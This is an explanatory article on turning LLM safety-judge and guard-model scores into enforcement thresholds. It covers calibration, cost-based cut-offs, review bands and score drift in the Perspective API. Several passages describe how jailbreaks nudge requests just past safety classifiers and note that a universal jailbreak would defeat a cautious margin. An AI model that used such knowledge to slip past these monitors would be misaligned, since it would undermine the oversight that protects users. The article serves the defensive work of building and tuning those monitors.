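# Turning AI safety scores into enforcement thresholds that stay valid

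## What a safety score is and what a threshold does with it

Companies that offer chatbots and other products built on large language models (LLMs) usually put a filter around the model. The filter checks user messages, model answers or whole conversations for content that the company's policy forbids, such as help with a cyberattack or encouragement of self-harm. Most of these filters first produce a number, called a safety score, which the system compares with a threshold. If the score is at or beyond the threshold, the system blocks the answer, cuts it off or sends the conversation to a human reviewer.

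The scoring software is often a language model too. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score text for safety or quality, and a guard model, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard family, is a judge trained only for safety. The threshold is one number in a settings file, and it does what the operator intended only while scores have the same relation to actual harm as when the operator picked it.

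### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to get a safety score is to give a general-purpose LLM a written rubric and a piece of text and ask it for a number from 0 to 100. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *FlexGuard* to produce training data for a guard model, using a rubric that divides the scale into five 20-point bands, from benign to extreme. They compared the LLM judge with human annotators on 1,000 items. The judge's scores rose fairly reliably with the humans' severity tiers (a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 is a perfect match in order). But the judge agreed with the humans' labels on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, and it was the best of the three judges they tried; GPT-5 agreed about half the time. So a judge can put items in roughly the right order while labelling many of them wrongly, which is a problem for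 an operator who wants to set a threshold at a specific score, such as 40.

Guard models more often answer with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model picks a word, it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every word it could produce. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe, the usual method takes the logits $z$ of the two label words, ignores all the others, and converts them:

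$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, an "unsafe" logit that is higher by 2 gives 0.88, and one that is higher by 5 gives 0.993. The score lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches how often items with that score are harmful.

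A probe is a small classifier trained on an LLM's activations instead of on words. Activations are the long list of numbers the LLM computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text and maps the average to a score between 0 and 1. Because the LLM computes the activations anyway, the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a second LLM would.

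The averaging step matters a lot because an attack buried in a very long prompt barely moves the average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this simple probe missed 99% of the long-prompt attacks. A design that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4% of them but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Probes also suit a first stage of monitoring because they need little compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using them to flag conversations, which a more compute-intensive monitor then examines. The Gemini team tried a version with two thresholds, using the probe alone for extreme scores and an LLM for those in between. Sending 8% of cases to the LLM gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the LLM alone, though the error bars were wide.

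### Probability, severity and confidence

All of these methods produce a number, which may be the probability that the content violates a policy, the severity of the harm if it does, or the judge's confidence in its verdict.

Google's *Safety settings*, a help page for developers, illustrates the gap between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might well get the higher probability of being unsafe, while many people would find the second more severe. The filter on that page acts on probability alone. For business customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a version that returns both numbers for each type of harm; in one sample output, a piece of dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43. Microsoft grades only severity, in four levels from safe to high, and the operator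 chooses the level at which flagging starts. (Microsoft's table calls the setting that flags the most content the "least restrictive", apparently by mistake.)

A probability must refer to a specific event, and *ProbGuard* (2026) defines that event unusually precisely. It scores an answer that a model is still writing, and the score is the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. To get training targets, *ProbGuard* has the model continue from the same point many times and estimates how often the result is unsafe.

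The term "confidence" is used more loosely. OpenAI describes each score from its moderation service as the model's confidence that the input contains a given category of content. Liu and colleagues use the term in a technical sense, to mean the probability a guard model assigns to whichever label it chose, so a model that puts 0.03 on "unsafe" has 97% confidence in "safe". They left commercial moderation services out of their tests because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

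Mixing up these readings measurably reduces accuracy. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark with a strict policy, under which everything above benign counts as unsafe, and a loose one, under which only the top two severity tiers do. They took the "unsafe" probability from Qwen3Guard, a guard model, and chose a separate threshold for each policy. On prompts, its F1 score (an accuracy measure that penalises both false flags and misses) fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. Some drop is expected because half the items are unsafe under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall as the target gets rarer. But on the same items, the score for FlexGuard, which they had trained to rate severity, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. Qwen3Guard's larger drop most likely comes from using a probability of violation as though it measured severity.

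### Counting the errors

Consider a service with 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is therefore 0.1%. Its judge scores each conversation from 0 to 100. Scores of harmless conversations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15. Harmful ones follow a normal curve with a mean of 67.5 and the same standard deviation. (Normal curves stray a little below 0 and above 100, which a real judge's scores would not, but nothing here depends on that.)

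The operator sets the threshold at 54.9, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie above that point, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the threshold flags, is 1%. The threshold is also 0.84 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the recall, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, is 80%.

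Flagging 1% of 999,000 harmless conversations produces 9,990 false flags, against 800 true ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%, so a reviewer would find about one harmful conversation in every 13 or 14 flagged.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall | False flags | True flags | Precision |
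|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.8% | 93% | 47,700 | 933 | 1.9% |
| 54.9 | 1.0% | 80% | 9,990 | 800 | 7.4% |
| 65 | 0.13% | 57% | 1,350 | 566 | 30% |

An ROC curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis (*Cost Curves*, 2006). Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for probes trained on synthetic data and tested on dissimilar real-world datasets.

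The judge in the example has an AUROC of about 0.99, but its precision at a threshold of 54.9 is only 7.4%. This is possible because precision depends on the base rate, while neither axis of the ROC curve does. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, the same judge at the same threshold would have a precision of nearly 99%. Test sets for guard models are often closer to that mix than to live traffic, so precision on a benchmark poorly predicts the precision reviewers will see on live traffic.

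### Which errors are worth making

None of this settles where the threshold should go. That depends on what each error costs. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of flagging a harmless conversation, $C_{FN}$ for the cost of missing a harmful one, and $p$ for the probability that the conversation at hand is harmful. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the conversation then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, since it is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

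$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is a 1/51 probability of harm, or about 2%, so the system should flag some conversations that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general form of this rule and makes the same point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

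Elkan's version also covers correct decisions that have a cost, and Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. One well-known credit dataset came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one. These costs should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way. Human review is similar, because a reviewer spends time on true flags as well as false ones. Assigning a cost of 1 to every review moves the cut-off in the example from 1/51 to 1/50, which hardly matters here but would if the two costs were closer together.

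Severity enters the rule through $C_{FN}$. If $C_{FN}$ is 500 for a more serious type of harm, the cut-off for that harm drops to 0.2%. A severity score can therefore help set $C_{FN}$, but it cannot replace $p$.

Kramár and colleagues gave their probes a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives among harmless questions about security. Weighting ordinary false positives ten times as heavily as misses is compatible with treating each miss as worse than each false flag, because the weights apply to error rates and attacks are rare. In the running example, one percentage point of false-positive rate is 9,990 conversations, while one point of recall is 10. If each false flag counts as 1 and each miss as 50, the two points count as 9,990 and 500, which is a weight of about 20 to 1 against false positives.

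### Why the rule needs a calibrated score

The cost rule uses $p$, but a judge gives a score. The score can be used in place of $p$ only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency. For example, about 20% of all items scored 0.2 should be harmful.

The running example's judge is very far from this. At a score of 54.9, the curve for harmful conversations is about 10.5 times as high as the curve for harmless ones. But harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so the odds of harm at that score are 10.5 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Someone who read the score as a percentage would think the probability was 55%. An operator who took the 2% from the cost rule and set the threshold at 2 points would flag 88% of harmless conversations.

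Done correctly, the conversion puts a 2% probability of harm at a score of 57.9. If a false flag costs 1 and a miss costs 50, the total cost is about 18,800 with the threshold at 57.9 and about 20,000 with it at 54.9. A threshold of 54.9 would minimize total cost if a miss cost about 95 times as much as a false flag. The 1% probability of harm at 54.9 differs from the 7.4% precision because precision averages over all conversations above the threshold, including those that score 80 or 90, while the cost rule uses the probability for a conversation right at the threshold.

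The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of items in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of items. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. One of them, WildGuard, classified prompts from jailbreak attacks (attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules) with an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%.

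Newer models have improved on this only somewhat. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen guard models and found average calibration errors from 8.75%, for its own LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8%. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, yet its calibration error was 13.8%. Ranking and calibration are separate properties. A judge that gave every conversation in the running example a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Even the lowest average error, about nine points, is large for an operator whose cut-off is 2%, although the error could be smaller at the low end of the scale.

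A judge's calibration also depends on the traffic it scores. Elkan proves a rule for adjusting a correct probability when the base rate changes, provided that harmful items and harmless items each look the same as before. The rule multiplies the odds of harm by the new base-rate odds and divides them by the old. A score of 54.9 from the example's judge would mean a 91% chance of harm on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, but it means a 1% chance in live traffic. LLaDA-Guard's conversion from raw score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common, so its output would need this correction before an operator could apply the cost rule to it. Lek and colleagues note that the true ratio is often unknown. Many operators who lack a calibrated score still find a workable threshold by trial on labelled data.

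### What "stays valid" can mean

An operator who has chosen a threshold of 54.9 will want it to keep working. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The goal of that recalibration is less clear, because a threshold can stay valid in three senses.

A threshold can keep the same number, so that the same judge, with the same prompt, still triggers action at a score of 54.9. It can keep the same meaning, so that the system acts wherever the chance of harm reaches 1%, whatever score now corresponds to that. Or it can keep the same error rates, at 1% false positives and 80% recall.

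On the day the operator sets the threshold, its number, its error rate and the chance of harm at that score all describe the same cutoff. They stop matching as soon as something changes, even if nobody alters the judge. Suppose the number of harmful conversations doubles to 2,000 and they look just like the earlier ones. A threshold of 54.9 still gives the same false-positive rate and recall, so it is still valid by number and by error rate. But a score of 54.9 now means a 2% chance of harm instead of 1%. To keep acting at a 1% chance, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 51.6, which would raise the false-positive rate to about 1.8%.

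## How thresholds on LLM-judge scores are chosen

An operator with a calibrated score and agreed costs can take the threshold from the cost rule. An operator who lacks either needs another method, and each common method relies on an assumption about the judge, the traffic or the policy.

### The default of 0.5

Many guard models come with no explicit threshold. They answer "safe" or "unsafe", whichever word has the higher logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the score computed from the two logits. Under the cost rule, 0.5 is the right threshold if the score is calibrated and a miss is exactly as bad as a false flag. Few safety teams would consider the two errors equally bad, and guard models' measured calibration errors are large.

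Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested the 0.5 threshold on *SEA-SafeguardBench*, their benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They varied the threshold for three models. For two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose further.

To see what a peak at 0.1 implies, write F1 in terms of true flags ($TP$), false flags ($FP$) and misses ($FN$):

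$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 is twice the number of harmful items flagged, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item that has a probability $p$ of being harmful adds $2p$ to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. For a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the best achievable F1. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

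A peak at 0.1 would then mean a best F1 of about 0.2, but both guard models separate harmful from harmless items far too well for that. More likely, their scores are too low, so an item scored 0.1 on this benchmark is harmful much more than 10% of the time. Llama Guard 3's errors fit this explanation. It correctly classified 87% of the cases in which the prompt and response were both harmless, but it labelled both safe in 25% of the cases in which both were harmful.

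This doesn't make 0.1 a better default for other judges. The third model, Gemma 3 27B, is a general-purpose LLM that Tasawong and colleagues prompted to act as a judge. It flagged too much at most thresholds, and changing the threshold barely affected its results.

### Maximising F1 on labelled data

The usual alternative to a default threshold is to score a set of human-labelled items, try every threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. This works even when the scores are badly calibrated, because it only requires that harmful items score higher than harmless ones. But F1 gives a miss and a false flag the same weight, and it depends on the base rate.

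Both problems are serious in the running example, where 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, the F1-maximising threshold is about 43. In live traffic, that threshold would produce about 62,500 false flags and 950 true ones. Maximising F1 on live traffic instead would put the threshold at about 71, where the system misses 59% of harmful conversations. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the combined errors are as bad as about 65,100 false flags at 43, 29,900 at 71, and 18,800 at 57.9, the threshold that the cost rule gives.

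Operators usually can't tune a threshold on a random sample of live traffic because it would contain too few harmful items. In the example, a random sample of 400 conversations would contain none about two times in three. Operators therefore build labelled sets with a much higher share of harmful items, and an F1 search on such a set finds the best threshold for the set's base rate rather than the live one. They can make better use of the same labels by measuring recall and the false-positive rate at each threshold, then calculating the total cost (or checking a false-positive budget) at the live base rate. This still assumes that the harmful items in the labelled set resemble those in live traffic.

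An F1 search can also produce a useless threshold. In the benchmark that Ding and colleagues built to test FlexGuard, half the items are unsafe under the strict policy, so a filter that flags every item has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.67. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly this F1 on both prompts and responses, and WildGuard did on responses, after the search chose a threshold for each. The search most likely set these thresholds so low that the models flagged everything.

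### Cut-offs written into the rubric

An operator with no labelled data can take the threshold from the scoring rubric. For FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues used the edges of the rubric's 20-point bands, setting the threshold at 20 for the strict policy, 40 for a moderate one in between and 60 for the loose one. They compared these cut-offs with ones tuned for F1 on a small validation set:

| Items | Policy | F1 with rubric cut-off | F1 with tuned cut-off |
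|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Strict | 80.6 | 84.0 |
| Prompts | Moderate | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Prompts | Loose | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| Responses | Strict | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| Responses | Moderate | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| Responses | Loose | 77.0 | 82.4 |

Tuning added about 1.5 points on average. Most of the gain came from responses under the loose policy and prompts under the strict one. Under the moderate policy, tuning made the results slightly worse, probably because the search fitted quirks of a small validation set.

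The rubric cut-offs do this well partly because of how Ding and colleagues trained the model. They used each training item's existing safe or unsafe label to rescale its LLM-judge score, so that safe items fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe items between 40 and 100. A raw score of 50, for instance, became 20 for a safe item and 70 for an unsafe one. A threshold of 40 therefore separates safe from unsafe training items by construction, and they also suggest 40 as the default when the operator has not specified a policy.

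A general-purpose LLM that has only read the rubric has had no such training. Applying a rubric cut-off to its scores assumes that it uses the bands as the rubric's writers intended, which is doubtful because LLM judges agree only modestly with human labels.

The operator's policy and the rubric must also agree on what counts as a violation. Ding and colleagues ran the guard model Qwen3Guard at a strict and a loose setting on public benchmarks, each with its own labels. Switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 63.8 to 81.3 on ToxicChat prompts but lowered it from 86.2 to 82.4 on Aegis 2.0 prompts. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the items and from what the labellers counted as a violation.

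A rubric defines how severe content must be before the policy forbids it. Even with a perfectly applied rubric, the operator also needs to know the base rate of violations and how much harm false flags and missed violations cause to decide how many false flags to accept.

### A margin on the cautious side

Where a miss could be catastrophic, an operator can deliberately set the threshold lower than it would to balance misses against false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on June 9, 2026. Classifiers (smaller AI systems) check requests and outputs, and Anthropic has them trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, a range it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

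In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests could benefit both attackers and defenders. Anthropic aims to block all requests in the first two categories. The margin mostly affects low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic doesn't consider this category highly concerning and expects to allow many of these requests, but it still blocks a large fraction so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

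In the cost rule, this is a very large $C_{FN}$, which pushes the cut-off probability towards zero. The cost rule leaves out Anthropic's other reason, which is that attackers change their prompts to get past the classifier, and many jailbreaks only get slightly past it. With a wide margin, a request that slips through this way is still likely to be one that Anthropic would otherwise have blocked only out of caution. This reasoning depends on most attacks shifting a request's score by a limited amount. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat a margin of any realistic width.

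Broad blocking hurts legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. The safeguards also interfered with independent tests. Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

### Moving the threshold or improving the score

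Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. Anthropic then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Requests on dual-use topics such as virology and toxicology still cause Fable 5 to fall back.

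An 85% drop in flags can come from a higher threshold, a better score or both, with very different effects on safety. In the running example, a threshold of 54.9 flags 10,790 conversations and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 66 cuts flags by 85%, to about 1,620, but catches only 54% of the harmful ones. If retraining instead raises the average score of harmful conversations from 67.5 to 80 and changes nothing else, a threshold of 67.2 produces about 1,630 flags and still catches 80% of the harmful conversations. On an ROC curve, raising the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, while a better score raises the curve.

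Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that the boundary has also moved to let more benign requests through. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no recall figures from before or after the change. A rewritten rulebook and new training data probably improved the score, but it is unknown how much of the 85% came from that improvement and whether any recall was lost.

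Retraining can also make a classifier more cautious. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. A lower threshold would also have both effects, so the 99% figure alone isn't evidence that the new classifier is better at separating harmful requests from benign ones.

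OpenAI's evaluation of a new image classifier avoids this ambiguity. The classifier, released on November 16, 2026, detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Although it is not an LLM judge, choosing its operating point (the recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold) involves the same trade-off. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.92.

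Two tools that find the same number of abusive images in the same uploads have the same recall, even if nobody knows how many abusive images the uploads contain. This comparison therefore holds recall roughly constant. Raising the old tool's threshold couldn't have produced the same result, because the tool would have missed some of the abusive images it found. An operator replacing one judge with another can choose the new threshold the same way, by adjusting it until the new judge finds as many harmful items as the old one and then comparing how many items each one flags.

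### Reading precision in live use

OpenAI (2026) published the classifier with a model card that has separate sections on offline and online evaluation. In the card, OpenAI explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content, argues that safety teams need this kind of information to set thresholds and plan reviewer staffing.

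Early users of the classifier reported results that measure different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This is close to a precision figure, but only for flags above a high threshold on fal's traffic. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one kind of content.

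Another platform can't infer its own precision from these numbers, because its base rate may differ. An operator can measure precision on its own traffic by having reviewers check a sample of flagged items. Live recall is much harder to measure. At a threshold of 54.9, the judge in the example misses 200 harmful conversations among the about 989,000 it doesn't flag. Reviewers picking unflagged conversations at random would read nearly 5,000 for each miss they found. This helps explain why companies more readily publish how many flags they have removed than how many harmful items they now miss.

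A single overall recall figure can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the classifier gives both abusive and harmless images in the first group lower scores, a lower threshold would close much of the gap but produce more false flags. If it is worse at separating abusive from harmless images in that group, only a better classifier will help. An operator can't tell which problem they have from recall at one threshold, and would also need each group's false-positive rate at several thresholds.

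### Two thresholds with human review between them

With a single threshold, a system must either act or not act on every case, even when the judge's score is uninformative. Many systems therefore use two thresholds. They block anything that scores above the upper one, allow anything below the lower one, and send the rest to a human reviewer.

The cost rule extends easily to this case. Let $C_R$ be the cost of one review, and assume that reviewers always decide correctly. Allowing a conversation has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and reviewing it costs $C_R$. Review is the cheapest of the three when

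$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}$$

If an operator assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrongful block, 50 to a miss and 0.2 to a review, reviewers should see every conversation with a probability of harm between 0.4% and 80%. For the judge in the example, that means scores from 50.3 to 83. The system would automatically block 151 harmful conversations and 13 harmless ones, and it would miss 126 harmful ones. The total penalty is about 10,800, compared with 18,800 for the best single threshold. But reviewers would have to read about 22,400 conversations. If they only have time for half, the operator has to narrow the range of scores sent to review.

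An LLM can do the first review of cases that fall between two thresholds, as in the two-threshold version of Google's Gemini probe. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar pattern at the delivery company DoorDash, where fast, cheap models filter out the obvious cases and an LLM scores the nuanced ones on several scales. DoorDash's system can also backtest a proposed rule by running it on past data before it goes live. Backtesting a pair of thresholds shows how much work they would create for reviewers.

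A review band, which sends middling scores to a human, assumes that hard cases get middling scores, and Tasawong and colleagues found that they often don't. Their benchmark includes a "sensitive" category for content that is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, including items on which four annotators couldn't reach a majority. The three models they examined frequently gave these items extreme scores, as if they were clearly safe or clearly harmful, rather than the middling scores the researchers expected. With judges like these, a review band would miss many of the cases that most need a human, and widening it would help little unless it covered nearly the whole scale. An operator can check for this by counting how many of the items its own labellers disagree about fall inside the band.

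### Asking for a verdict instead of a score

The problems with scores have led some developers to drop them and ask the judge for a verdict, such as "violates the policy" or "does not violate it". The best argument for this is that people write safety policies in words, and an LLM can read them, reason about the case and decide. Scoring adds a step that nobody has properly defined. If the judge doesn't distinguish consistently between a 55 and a 65, a threshold of 60 only looks precise. With verdicts, the operator can change a policy by editing text that colleagues can read and dispute, without collecting labels for a new threshold search. OpenAI designed its open gpt-oss-safeguard models for this use, and its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for classifying content against a policy the operator supplies.

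Verdicts also do well in tests. Ding and colleagues gave general-purpose LLMs the rubric for each policy and asked for a yes-or-no decision. On prompts, one of these LLMs, Doubao-1.8, had an average F1 of 77.3 and scored 73.8 under its worst policy. Qwen3Guard, with a threshold tuned separately for each policy, averaged 75.1 and scored 67.1 under its worst. On responses, GPT-5's verdicts averaged 77.4, compared with 76.6 for Qwen3Guard with tuned thresholds. For a judge like Gemma 3 27B, whose results hardly change with the threshold, a score is little more useful to the operator than a verdict.

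A judge that gives verdicts instead of scores also applies a threshold, but it is hidden in the wording of the prompt and in the model's training, so nobody can read its value or move it by a known amount. Telling a judge to flag "only clear violations" will probably reduce false flags, but the operator has to test the new prompt to learn by how much. Suppose the operator in the running example has 10,790 flags and enough reviewers for 5,000. If the judge gives scores, the operator can use the stored scores to find that a threshold of 59.4 reduces the flags to a number the reviewers can handle. If it gives verdicts, the operator has to keep rewording the prompt and rerunning the judge until the number of flags fits.

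FlexGuard's results give this reply some support. With its rubric cut-offs and no tuning, it beat the best verdict results from the three prompted LLMs under every policy, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But Ding and colleagues had trained FlexGuard on the rubric, while the LLMs only read it in a prompt, so the training may explain the difference. A cleaner test would compare scores and verdicts from the same model on the same items.

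Asking a judge for several verdicts on the same item produces something like a score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes evaluating the image generator by running a grader with high reasoning effort and taking the consensus of ten judgements. The number of "violating" votes can range from zero to ten, and the number required for a consensus is a threshold on that scale. An operator could raise it from five to eight to reduce false flags, though ten verdicts take ten times the computation of one. This works only if the judge's votes split on borderline items. If the judge returns the same verdict all ten times, moving the threshold has no effect and the operator can only adjust the prompt.

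## The case for freezing the judge and the threshold

The simplest way to keep a threshold valid is to change nothing that affects the score. A threshold of 54.9 is chosen for one version of one judge, with one prompt, one rubric and one set of decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words). Supporters of freezing want the operator to keep all of these fixed, and to choose the threshold again whenever any of them changes.

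Freezing the judge and the threshold requires few assumptions, which is the best argument for it. It only involves sending the same text to the same software, whereas keeping a score's meaning or error rate constant requires labelled data and a statistical estimate, either of which can be wrong. If a user banned in March appeals in November, the platform can rerun the decision and get the same answer. Freezing also makes other problems easier to find. If flags jump by 40% in a week, the cause is almost certainly a change in traffic, because the judge hasn't changed.

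### What to record

An operator can rerun a past decision only with a full record of how the system reached it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, recommend archiving scores together with the query date, the threshold and the API version, and disclosing the parameters and system prompt of any LLM that judges toxicity. For a safety filter the list is somewhat longer:

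- the exact text the judge received, including any earlier messages
- the judge's dated version name or, if the operator runs the model itself, the weights file and the software that runs it
- the full prompt, with the rubric and the policy
- the decoding settings, and the number of runs if the operator averages several
- the rule that turns the judge's output into a score, such as the two-logit formula
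- the score, the date, the threshold, and whether a score exactly equal to the threshold counts

Even small details like these have caused problems for researchers. The paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used dataset, counts a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, but the paper's code requires more than 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the service that produced the scores evaluated only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult at character 600 had no effect. The service's documentation didn't mention this limit.

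### How the Perspective API's scores changed

That service is the Perspective API, and it provides the main evidence for freezing because its users couldn't freeze it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a conversation. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, told users it couldn't announce every update, and gave them no access to earlier versions.

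In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored identical text to measure how much Perspective's toxicity scores had changed. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation, with Perspective scores from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

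The scores for whole sentences show what this would do to a threshold. The dataset's creators had picked the sentences so that a quarter of them fell in each quarter of the scale:

| Score for the whole sentence | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

On these sentences, a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would have lost half its flags, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would have lost 79%. To flag as many sentences as before, the first platform would have had to lower its threshold to about 0.25 and the second to about 0.5.

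The old and new models would still have flagged different sentences. The score for a prompt about arthropods being invertebrates dropped from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. A prompt containing an obscenity in an unusual spelling rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The new model was clearly better on these examples, but no threshold on its scale could reproduce the old decisions.

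The table probably overstates what a live platform would have seen. The creators selected sentences by their 2020 scores, and highly toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the top quarter likely included many that the old model had scored too high. Almost any new model would have scored those lower, because it would make different mistakes.

A second test by Pozzobon and colleagues largely avoids this problem. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, used Perspective to score the outputs of 37 language models, and nobody had selected those outputs by score. Each model's result dated from when it was added to the benchmark. Rescoring all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

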